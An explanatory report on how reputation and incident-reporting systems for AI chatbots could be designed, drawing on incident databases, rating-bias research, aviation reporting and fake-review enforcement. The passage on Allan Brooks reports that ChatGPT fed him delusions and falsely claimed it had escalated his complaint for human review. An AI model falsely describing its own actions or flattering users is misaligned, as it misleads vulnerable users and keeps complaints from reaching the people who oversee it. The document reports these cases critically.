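| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public authorities and civil rights | 8 |
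| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Scams, influence campaigns, sexual images and misuse of people's identities make up 76 of the 148 entries. Most of these involve somebody using AI to deceive or hurt another person, so they provide little evidence of how well a product serves its own users. Only 11 entries are about chatbots' responses to people at risk.

The numbers also depend on what interested the editors. Of the 25 entries on political influence, 14 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed stories about manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press for earlier cases. His search preserved cases the international press had mostly missed, but it does not mean Kosovo has more political deepfakes than other countries.

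The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection with far less human judgment. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out events in which AI has caused harm or plausibly could. The OECD does not check the articles for accuracy, and on its website it describes the tool as a monitor of "media discourse".

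In early December 2026 the OECD monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards, roughly 600 more than three weeks earlier. One of its newest entries concerned warnings that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse around the world, a forecast of harm that had not yet happened. The OECD's own analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. This is a sound use of the data because it measures journalists' attention without treating it as a measure of how often AI fails.

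MIT's tracker contains the same cases as the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the two doesn't confirm either. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model rates each case for 13 kinds of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT also warns that voluntary submission biases the sample, and that rating single incidents misses harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

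#### Why the databases cannot rank systems

Suppose one chatbot has 500 million users and 40 entries in a database, and another has 5 million users and 4 entries. The larger one has ten times as many entries, but the smaller one has ten times as many per user. Even the per-user comparison is unreliable, because it assumes that journalists watch both products equally closely. Atherton and McGregor expect prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language news to be overrepresented. Harm inside private organisations is probably underrepresented. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of how much people use each system.

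McGregor uses self-driving cars to show why that measure matters. As the cars spread, the total number of crashes could rise even though each mile is getting safer. For chatbots, the equivalent of miles might be the number of medical questions people ask, which outsiders seldom know.

Names also cause trouble because a product can keep its name for years while the vendor replaces nearly everything inside it, so entries from 2022 and 2026 may describe different technology. Editors sometimes merge duplicate names, which can change a company's count even though nothing new has happened. Visitors to the OECD site can filter cases by country, industry and type of harm, but not by vendor or product.

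Dai and her co-authors do not count these databases as aggregated individual reporting, because most entries are news events, which can involve any AI system. Combining the entries shows roughly how often each kind of event makes the news, but not how a particular system behaves.

They exclude some other collections for different reasons. Companies that pay outsiders to find bugs usually fix each one separately without looking for patterns. Anthropic's Clio tool groups Claude conversations by topic, but it covers all of them, not just those in which somebody thought something had gone wrong. LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, produces a ranking, but a vendor cannot learn from its model's rank what to repair. All of these can still complement a reporting system, which would take much of its machinery from bug reports.

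### Answering complaints or counting them

When someone complains about her bank to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the bureau forwards the complaint and the bank must respond, which benefits her. Dai and her co-authors argue that this procedure settles complaints one at a time and neglects patterns across them. Several academic studies have found troubling patterns in the complaint database, but Dai and her co-authors know of no further enforcement or legislation that resulted. They may be missing some cases, since regulators do not always reveal what prompted an investigation.

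Two smaller projects aimed to produce statistics from the start. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to collect people's accounts of YouTube videos they regretted seeing. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English had the worst experience. FairFare collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers to find out their average earnings and how many of them are underpaid. According to Dai and her co-authors, drivers have used its figures to organise, and the figures have directly influenced legislation.

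In both projects, people had already suspected the problem. YouTube felt obliged to answer Mozilla's figures in public, though it could have dismissed a single viewer's complaint as an oddity. It never said whether it changed anything as a result.

This comparison is suggestive at best. The bureau accepts complaints about a whole industry, while Mozilla and FairFare each asked a narrow question. Dai and her co-authors also chose the two projects as examples of success. Still, the projects suggest that an operator rating chatbots could first read open-ended reports to learn what goes wrong, then recruit volunteers to measure how often one particular problem occurs.

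People who get a bad answer from a chatbot still have few places to report it besides the vendor. In June 2026 Dai and her co-authors knew of no public system like theirs for AI in mainstream use. The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. New York's new law on the largest AI models created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents, but the law makes developers responsible for reporting them.

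Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York should collect reports from everyone who supplies or deploys AI. People can download open models and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what goes wrong. They add that no standards exist for AI incidents, so the operator of a new reporting system would have to design its own form.

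### A sample report

The woman with the blood clot might send an outside operator a report like the following, which separates her account of what happened from her guess about the cause.

| Question | Her answer | What the operator uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Who are you? | The user | Separating users from relatives and others, and finding duplicates |
| Which product, and how did you reach it? | Chatbot A, phone app, free plan | Keeping different products that use the same model apart |
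| Which version? | The app doesn't show one | Recorded if known |
| When? | Saturday, November 14, 2026, about 9 p.m. | Working out the version from release notes |
| Any special settings? | It remembers my earlier chats | Explaining why others may get a different answer |
| What were you using it for? | A health question about myself | Rating medical use separately |
| What did you ask? | Whether pain in my calf after a long flight could wait until Monday | Finding similar reports |
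| What did the system do? | Told me to rest and stretch. It didn't mention blood clots | Describing the fault |
| What happened next? | I stayed at home that night. On Sunday a doctor found a clot | Judging how serious it was |
| How do you know the answer was wrong? | The doctor said I should have come in the same day | Distinguishing a doctor's opinion from the user's own |
| Has it happened more than once? | I asked again on Monday in a new chat, and it told me to see a doctor at once | Detecting answers that vary |
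| What do you think caused it? | Maybe it ignored the flight | A lead to check |
| What evidence can you share? | The text of that one answer and the conversation's identification number, but not for publication | Checking the report, with the vendor's help if she agrees |
| Have you told anyone else? | I gave the answer a thumbs-down in the app | Avoiding a double count if the vendor shares its own reports |

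## Getting people to report, and to report candidly

The woman with the blood clot filled in a form, but most people in her position never will. Those who do differ from the rest, so the total can mislead even if every report is honest.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot a medical question. It gives 500 of them a very good answer, 300 a bad answer that they notice, and the other 9,200 an ordinary one. One in ten of the users with very good answers reports, as does one in five of those with bad answers and one in 200 of the rest. The operator receives 50 positive reports, 60 complaints and 46 neutral reports, so 38% of the reports are complaints, although only 3% of the answers were bad. If embarrassment kept all but one of the users with bad answers from reporting, complaints would make up 1% of the reports. Having ten times as many users would make either figure more precise but wouldn't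 correct the bias.

*Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), a survey of the research, separates two causes of this distortion. People who buy a product tend to expect to like it, and among buyers, those with extreme experiences are the most likely to write reviews. Whether happy or unhappy customers post more varies from site to site. In one set of hotel reviews, very unhappy guests posted more often than very happy ones, but elsewhere unhappy customers often say nothing or complain only to customer service. People are also more likely to review a hotel when it is raining where they live, and they give it a lower rating.

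### Silent buyers on eBay

An eBay buyer can rate a sale as positive, neutral or negative, or leave no rating. The site shows what percentage of a seller's ratings are positive. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) found that this percentage averaged 99.3% and that the median seller had 100%. A seller with 98% was in the bottom tenth.

More sales went wrong than the ratings suggest. Of more than 44 million American sales in October 2011, 0.39% received a negative rating, but buyers opened formal disputes on more than 1% of them, even though a dispute takes much more effort than a rating.

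Nosko and Tadelis suspected that disappointed buyers often leave no rating, so they calculated each seller's "effective percent positive", which is positive ratings divided by all sales, including unrated ones. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, so eBay shows 99% for both. If the first made 120 sales and the second made 150, the first seller's effective percent positive is 99/120, or 82.5%, and the second seller's is 66%. The average across all sellers was 64%.

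This does not mean that 36% of eBay's sales disappointed the buyer, because about 35% of buyers leave no rating, and many of them are satisfied but busy. The measure is useful for comparing sellers, and Nosko and Tadelis tested it by following new buyers. Those who bought from a seller in the top quarter on this measure were about four percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than those who bought from a seller in the bottom quarter. eBay did not display the measure, so buyers could not have used it to choose.

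Nosko and Tadelis also ran an experiment in which eBay moved sellers with high effective scores up the search results for a tenth of its American traffic, for about three weeks in December 2011. Of those users, 61.9% came back to buy again, compared with 61.6% of the control group. Adjusting for users' earlier behaviour shrank the gap to about a third of that size, but it remained statistically significant.

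Chatbot vendors could calculate a similar figure. If the share of answers that get a thumbs-up fell after an update while thumbs-downs stayed level, more users might be disappointed without saying so. But the comparison works only if the app asks for ratings equally often before and after. The figure would also be easy to manipulate once public. Nosko and Tadelis advised eBay against displaying their measure, because sellers would press silent buyers for positive feedback, and suggested using it only to rank search results.

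### Why ratings rise

Criticizing someone is riskier than praising them. eBay's ratings are not anonymous, and sellers have threatened buyers over bad ratings and taken one buyer to court. Before eBay changed its rules in 2008, sellers responded to more than a third of negative ratings by rating the buyer negatively, according to a study that Sterner cites.

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) examines the effect of such pressure over many years in a large online labour market, where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data.

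Ratings may have risen because workers got better. To check, the researchers used the comments that employers wrote beside the stars as a second measure of satisfaction. They trained a program on 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter to predict the stars from the words, then applied it to later comments. For early 2016, the program predicted an average of 4.25 stars, but employers gave 4.86. The average in the earliest quarter was 3.96, so higher satisfaction accounts for 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise and lower standards account for the other 0.61, or 68%.

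With a larger set of comments from a later period, the estimate was 57%. The researchers also compared 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015, which put the share at about 52%. For instance, the 2020 version of *Reputation Inflation* reports that employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. An earlier draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), estimated 35–45%, so the share depends on the method. All these methods assume that words kept their meaning. If "great" has also come to mean less, standards have fallen further than the estimates suggest.

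#### Candour in private

In April 2013 the platform began asking employers whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project, and promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public. Of those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. Almost no employers praised a worker in private and criticised them in public. Employers with a low private opinion were also far more likely to leave no public rating, which supports Nosko and Tadelis's suspicion about silent buyers.

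In March 2015 the platform began to show each worker's average private score, by then on a ten-point scale, on the worker's profile. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that workers could not tell which employer had given which rating. The scores began rising immediately, while the wording of employers' comments hardly changed. At that pace, the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years.

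Most employers had little reason to fear a worker who could not identify them, so Filippas and colleagues suspect that many did not want to damage the worker's prospects. Some may also have doubted that the scores were anonymous. Either way, anonymity was not enough to keep ratings honest once they could affect the worker.

#### A small model of the process

In the researchers' model, an employer who receives bad work will report it only if *b* > *c* × Δ*w*. *b* is what telling the truth is worth to her, Δ*w* is the pay the worker loses because of a bad rating, and *c* is the share of that loss she feels herself, through guilt or fear.

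Suppose half of all workers succeed at 90% of jobs and half at 50%, and that a successful job is worth $100. If every employer rates honestly, a worker whose last rating was good can expect about $76 for the next job, and one whose last rating was bad about $57. A bad rating therefore costs the worker $19 compared with a good one. An employer who feels a fifth of that loss, or $3.80, will praise bad work unless honesty is worth more than that to her.

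As more employers do this, a good rating becomes less informative to the next employer, and the pay that goes with it falls towards $70. The loss from a bad rating shrinks towards $13, so fewer additional employers are tempted to lie. Ratings in the model therefore climb quickly at first and then level off, as they did in the labour market.

The model has only two ratings and leaves out another pressure that the researchers describe on five-star scales. Once nearly everyone has 4.9 stars, four stars marks a worker as poor, so a kind employer will avoid giving that score, even though it would have been respectable in 2007.

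### Which of these pressures chatbot users feel

Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation in ratings of products, and observe that these ratings have lower averages and more spread, and sometimes fall over time. This is good news for ratings of AI systems, since giving a chatbot one star doesn't reduce any worker's income.

Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may be reluctant to criticize it because, unlike most products, it talks back. When hotels began replying to bad reviews on a travel site, fewer guests left bad reviews, although the hotels had not improved. Filippas and colleagues suggest that the replies embarrassed guests or reminded them that a person would read the criticism. A chatbot user may also fear losing the chatbot she is attached to, because the vendor may change it in response to her complaint. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025,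 users who missed it protested until the company brought it back for paying customers.

Fear of exposure probably keeps more people from reporting than affection for the AI does. A complaint about medical advice can reveal an illness, and other reports can reveal the user's own lapses. A doctor who reports that an AI scribe invented a prescription may have to admit that she signed the note without reading it. An employee who reports that a chatbot made up sales figures reveals that he used it, perhaps against company rules.

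### Immunity for pilots who report

Pilots are in a similar position to that doctor, since the person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who caused it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which offers partial immunity, grew out of the investigation of a 1974 airline crash. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the investigation showed that the parties in aviation were not sharing what they knew.

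The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence. It pays for the reporting system but does not run it. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, receives the reports. FAA Safety Briefing (2010) explains that NASA removes identifying details before passing them on. Anyone may report, including mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts include retired air traffic controllers and working and retired pilots, who can understand what a report describes.

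A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it can escape the penalty under four conditions, which NASA lists:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it does not show that the pilot is unfit to hold a licence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years;
- the pilot sends the report within ten days.

Accidents and crimes get neither immunity nor confidentiality. If someone reports one anyway, NASA forwards the report with the name attached.

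AOPA says that pilots often file to obtain the waiver. The promise therefore brings in reports, but it also affects which events get reported. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed his mistake has a stronger reason to file than one who thinks nobody saw it. An unusually large number of reports about one kind of error may partly mean that controllers are good at spotting it.

The operator of an AI reputation system can copy the separation between collecting reports and punishing people, and remove names, but it cannot waive penalties that somebody else imposes. In the doctor's case, the hospital would have to promise not to discipline staff for overlooking a scribe's error if they report it promptly. The operator could ask hospitals for that promise before inviting their staff to report. It should also publish the exceptions, as NASA does, because if one person reported in confidence and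 then lost her job, many others would probably stay silent. Most private users have broken no rule and need no immunity, so confidentiality matters more for them.

### Paying for reviews

Many people stay silent because a review takes time and benefits only strangers. Airbnb tested whether paying them would help. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyses the experiment, which ran from April 2014 to May 2016 and covered about 655,000 homes that had no reviews. Airbnb emailed a reminder to guests who had not written a review eight or nine days after leaving. For a randomly chosen half of the homes, the email also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

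The coupon raised the share of guests who reviewed from 24% to 37%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41. The offer seemed to draw out guests with less flattering opinions, but the homes whose guests received it sold no more nights over the next 120 days. People who later stayed in those homes booked slightly fewer nights on Airbnb in the following year than people who stayed in the other homes, which suggests that they enjoyed their stays a little less. In a blog post about the study, Fradkin argues that the paid reviews reflected the quality of the homes less well than the unpaid ones.

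The coupon attracted guests on cheaper and shorter stays, which may be one reason for this. Even when offered $25, guests who had complained to Airbnb were less likely to write a review than those who had not, so some of the most useful reviews were still missing.

Airbnb's design also limited the effect of an extra review. Homes without a paid review soon got an unpaid one, and their median wait was only six days longer. The site showed a star rating only after a home had three ratings, and rounded it to the nearest half star. An extra report could matter more for a chatbot's rating for a rare use, such as questions about children's medicines, because that rating might rest on very few reports.

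An operator that pays for ratings should randomly choose whom to ask and offer the same amount for praise and criticism. It should then check whether the new ratings agree with an independent measure, such as physicians' judgments of a sample of answers. If Airbnb had looked only at the number of reviews and how critical they were, it would have concluded that the coupons worked.

### Rewarding honesty that nobody can check

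People who are paid for reports can collect the money by ticking boxes at random, and an operator cannot verify whether an answer seemed evasive to the person who read it. Economists have designed payments that still make honest reporting the best strategy. One is peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. It scores each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's.

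Suppose half of all medical chatbots are reliable and give 10% of users a bad answer, while the other half are unreliable and give 50% a bad answer. Everyone knows these figures but not which kind a particular chatbot is. Ann and Ben, who have never met, use the same chatbot.

If Ann gets a bad answer, the chance that the chatbot is unreliable rises from one half to five sixths. The chance that Ben also got a bad answer is then 5/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10%, or about 43%. If Ann gets a good answer, the chance that Ben got a bad one is about 24%.

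The operator cannot simply pay Ann and Ben for agreeing. Even after a bad answer, Ann should still think there is a 57% chance that Ben got a good one, so she would do better to say "good". Instead, the operator treats her report as a forecast of the chance that Ben will report "bad", which is 43% if she reports "bad" and 24% if she reports "good". The operator pays her $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. If both report "bad", the error is 0.57 and she gets 68 cents. If she reports "bad" and he reports "good", the error is 0.43 and she gets 81 cents.

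| Ann's experience | Chance that Ben reports "bad" | Average pay if she is honest | Average pay if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | 43% | 75.4 cents | 71.8 cents |
| Good answer | 24% | 81.6 cents | 78.0 cents |

In both cases, Ann earns only 3.6 cents more by being honest than by lying, provided that Ben is honest too. If lying were worth 50 cents to Ann, the operator would have to raise the maximum payment to about $14 a report to outweigh that.

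A worse problem is that people can earn more by lying together. If everyone always reports "good", each person earns 94 cents, compared with an average of about 80 cents for honest reporting, and nobody gains by being the only truthful one. The operator must also know the 10% and 50% in advance, but it is collecting reports to learn figures like these.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not need those figures. It asks each person to answer a question and to predict how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

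Suppose the chatbot is unreliable, so that half of a large group report "bad". Those who got a bad answer predict that 43% of the group will report "bad", and those who got a good one predict 24%. The Bayesian truth serum combines these predictions with a geometric mean, giving 32.4%. Each report's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its combined prediction. The score for "bad" is ln(50/32.4), or about +0.43. The combined prediction for "good" is 65.5%, so its score is ln(50/65.5), or about −0.27. A second score rewards accurate predictions, which discourages people from faking them.

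This favours honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. If Ann gets a bad answer from an AI system, she expects bad answers to be more common than the average person does. She therefore thinks others will underestimate how common "bad" reports are, and expects reporting "bad" to earn the higher score. If she had got a good answer, she would expect the same of "good".

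These methods are far more common in experiments and surveys than on public rating sites. It seems odd to ask someone who wants to complain about a chatbot for predictions, and few people would understand the logarithmic scoring well enough to see why they should be honest. The methods also assume that people start from similar beliefs and do not coordinate, which is hard to guarantee on the open internet.

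At best these methods elicit sincere opinions, so they cannot replace expert checks where users fail to notice a chatbot's errors.

### Feedback inside the chat window

Chatbot users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as soon as they read it, when they know least about how good it is. The woman with the sore calf may well have been grateful on Saturday night to hear that she could rest, and she pressed thumbs-down only after a doctor had found the clot. Few people go back to rate an answer later. An instant rating mostly records whether the answer pleased the user, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o's flattery.

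Some users complain to the chatbot itself instead of using the buttons. Allan Brooks was one of them, as Adler (2025) describes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands.

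When Brooks realised that this was false, he wrote that somebody needed to report it to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. He asked whether that was true, and it assured him that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had added a manual one. When he asked about the status of his report a few hours later, ChatGPT answered that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

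ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

Brooks doubted the answers and wrote to OpenAI's support team, offering complete transcripts. After an automated screening message, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He replied that he was reporting serious psychological harm. Support then explained that chatbots can make things up and suggested that he press thumbs-down on bad answers. He wrote a third time and still got no sign that anyone had engaged with the details.

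This one case does not show how often ChatGPT made such promises. Adler mentions another user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. A chatbot that falsely says it has passed on a complaint does more damage than one that offers no way to complain. Brooks was suspicious enough to look for another way to report, but a more trusting user would have waited for a reply, and the vendor would have had no record of the complaint.

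Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly. A vendor could also build the reporting function that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have, so that a user who asks the chatbot to report a problem gets a real form. An outside operator cannot control what the chatbot promises, but it can email each reporter a numbered receipt and explain that a complaint without a receipt number was not received.

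### Choosing the questions, the moment and the people

An operator who controls the form can easily prevent some of these distortions by asking about events rather than satisfaction. "Did you later learn that any of the answer was wrong?" has a yes or no answer that doesn't depend on how generously a person gives stars. Keeping the wording the same from year to year makes it easier to see whether standards have shifted. For overall ratings, a few fixed descriptions such as "I had to redo the work myself" will probably hold their meaning better than a number, although the rising score for "terrible" work shows that the meaning of words can shift too.

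Asking about each quality separately also helps. Sterner cites evidence that restaurants' ratings fall when they raise their prices. Similarly, a programmer who has just used up his weekly allowance may mark down good answers.

The form should hide other people's ratings until the user has submitted her own. Sterner describes an experiment on a social news site in which researchers gave some posts an artificial positive first rating, which made later positive ratings 32% more likely.

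Timing involves a trade-off. Memory is best immediately after a conversation, but the consequences appear later, and each day of delay loses some respondents. Asking the same people twice gets around part of the problem:

| When | Whom to ask | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | Randomly chosen users | What did you want? Did the answer address it? |
| A few days later | The same users | Did you act on the answer? Have you learned since that any of it was wrong, and how? |
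| At any time | Anyone | What happened? |

Individual answers should stay private, with only totals published. Experience in the labour market suggests that people are more candid when their answers are private, but that this effect fades once the totals can hurt someone they sympathise with. Chatbot users have less reason for such sympathy, so their private answers may stay candid for longer, unless the product is small and they know its developer.

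Inviting users at random removes much of the advantage that loud or unusually motivated people have in an open complaint box. The operator should publish how many people it asked as well as how many answered, since with a 5% response rate, the answers may come from the same people with extreme opinions who fill review sites. A vendor can easily send these invitations, but an outsider has to recruit its own panel, as Mozilla did with its browser extension for YouTube, and panel volunteers are not typical users either.

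Random invitations are also poor at finding rare harms. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, there is an 82% chance that none of 2,000 randomly chosen users has experienced it. The form that anyone can fill in at any time has to stay open to catch those cases.

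## Checking that reports are genuine

If anyone can fill in a form at any time, people with a reason to lie can fill it in too. Nothing in the blood-clot report would be hard to invent, and a vendor's rival could write fifty similar reports in an afternoon.

### Who would lie, and why

Vendors have the most to gain from faking feedback, either to praise their own systems or to bury complaints under ordinary-looking satisfied reports. Rivals have a motive to invent reports of dangerous answers. Campaigners might exaggerate for a cause, even a small one. In August 2025, for example, the users who wanted GPT-4o restored could have flooded a public rating of its replacement with complaints. Someone suing a vendor might be tempted to add false reports, because many similar reports could be used as evidence of a pattern. People who sell reviews will praise or attack any system a customer names.

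The operator of a reputation system can lie too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the review platform Sitejabber of inflating its clients' average ratings and review counts, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*.

Software that looks for large groups of fake reports can catch a vendor trying to raise its average rating, because that takes thousands of bland reports, which tend to leave a pattern. It will miss the handful of detailed fakes that a litigant needs.

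### Fake reviews in ordinary markets

Some Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and offer to compensate people who buy a product and praise it. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, sent research assistants into these groups for nine months and tracked about 1,500 of the products promoted there. After a seller began recruiting, the product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20.

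Sellers often cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused all of that rise. In March 2020, Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews, and sellers who happened to recruit just before or during the purge got little for their money. To separate the effect of the reviews from other causes, He and colleagues compared these sellers with those who recruited at other times. They estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

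Fake reviews apparently led buyers to worse products than the reviews suggested, rather than helping good new products get noticed, which would have done less harm. Eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, their products' average rating had fallen from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, and one-star reviews made up a much larger share of the total, especially for young products.

On Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, software sets aside reviews that look suspicious. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) found that the software had set aside roughly 16% of restaurant reviews. According to a Boston University summary of an earlier version, restaurants trying to offset bad reviews were the worst offenders at faking reviews, and chains were the least likely to do it. Some restaurants posted false complaints about competitors.

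The 16% is the share of reviews the software suspected were fake, and Zervas warned in The Harvard Crimson that the software can hide real reviews and publish fake ones. Suppose 160 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and a filter catches 80% of those but also hides 5% of the genuine ones. It hides 128 fake and 42 genuine reviews, or 17% of the total, which is close to the true share of 16%. But about a quarter of the hidden reviews are genuine, and 32 fakes are still on the site.

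Language models make such filtering harder, because a faker no longer has to copy and paste. One person can ask a chatbot for a thousand accounts of a missed blood clot, each with a different airport and doctor. *There Should Be a Price to Pay for Knowingly Lying to Consumers*, an article by the watchdog Truth in Advertising, reports the FTC's allegation that the supplement seller TruHeight used thousands of fabricated reviews, some written by employees and others by AI chatbots.

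#### The American rule against fake reviews

The Consumer Reviews Rule, in force since October 2024, bars businesses from using fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or suppressing bad ones. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation (Inside Privacy, *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*). A company may not pass off a website it controls as an independent reviewer (Kelley Drye, *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule*), so a vendor could not lawfully hide its control of a reputation system.

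The FTC first publicly enforced the rule on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. On the same day it withdrew an earlier order against an AI company over fake reviews, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). That suggests the agency is more interested in businesses that post fake reviews than in the makers of tools that could write them.

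Formal cases followed in 2026. TruHeight, which marketed supplements as making children taller, agreed to pay $750,000 to settle charges over its health claims and reviews. The FTC said some of the reviews came from employees and from customers who got free products for five stars. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. In November the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle federal claims that it had deceived customers, according to CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims*. *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026) lists suppressing negative reviews among those claims.

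The threat of such penalties should discourage established vendors, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose. It offers little protection against campaigners and anonymous sellers of reviews. Prosecutors also act long after people have relied on the false ratings, so an operator needs checks of its own.

### A public registry for rating AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents and recording feedback about them. These agents are programs that offer services, such as trading or data analysis, to people or other programs. The records are stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy. ERC-8004 went live in early 2026 on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains.

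Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating in a registry of AI agents up to May 13, 2026, about 155,000 ratings. The registry does not require reviewers to show that they have used an agent. It only prevents an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, and an owner can get around this by opening a new account (a wallet) and putting a little money in it.

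A Sybil attack is one party posing as many independent reporters. Xiong and colleagues looked for such attacks by tracing where each reviewer's wallet first got money and flagging groups of reviewers whose first money came from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
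| Ratings that flagged reviewers wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents with no rating left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Wallets first funded from the same source may belong to strangers, since an exchange could pay many customers from one account. But the behaviour of some groups is harder to explain innocently. On Base, 80 wallets with the same funder each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never did anything again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of their ratings were 70.

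Removing the flagged ratings left most agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no reputation. On Ethereum, most rated agents had no flagged ratings. Among those with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by about 16 points for agents that advertised a service somebody could hire. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings had lowered the median score by 9 points, so not all of them were meant as praise, and some may only have been meant to make agents look busy.

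#### Why a fake costs so little

Each rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. A single rating can distort an agent's score because the registry accepts almost any number and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 gives only limited protection against fake ratings. To raise an average from *m* to a target *t*, a faker needs *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) perfect ratings, where *n* is the number of ratings the agent already has. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four perfect ratings to reach 90. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. If the score were the median rating (the middle value when ratings are in order) instead of the average,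 a faker would have to supply about half of all ratings to control it.

The average was not very meaningful to begin with, because some reviewers rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same label, and several hundred entries recorded revenue in dollars.

Reviewers could attach proof that they had paid the agent, but fewer than 1% of ratings included any. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Nobody checks the proof, so a faker can enter anything in that field.

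The ERC-8004 specification warns that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil attacks and leaves filtering to other services, which had not yet emerged. The market was also tiny. The median agent on Base with a traceable payment had received 70 cents, though that was 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. A vendor with millions of subscribers would have a much stronger motive to cheat, and a web form that asks only for an email address is about as easy to flood as an ERC-8004 registry.

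### Why somebody has to vouch for reporters

In 2002 John Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks under realistic conditions. In these attacks, one party creates many fake identities. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, reviews this result and a later proof that a rule for computing reputation cannot resist fake identities if it treats all accounts alike. So an operator has to require something that takes money or effort to fake, either to open an account or for an account to be trusted more than others.

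### Proof of use

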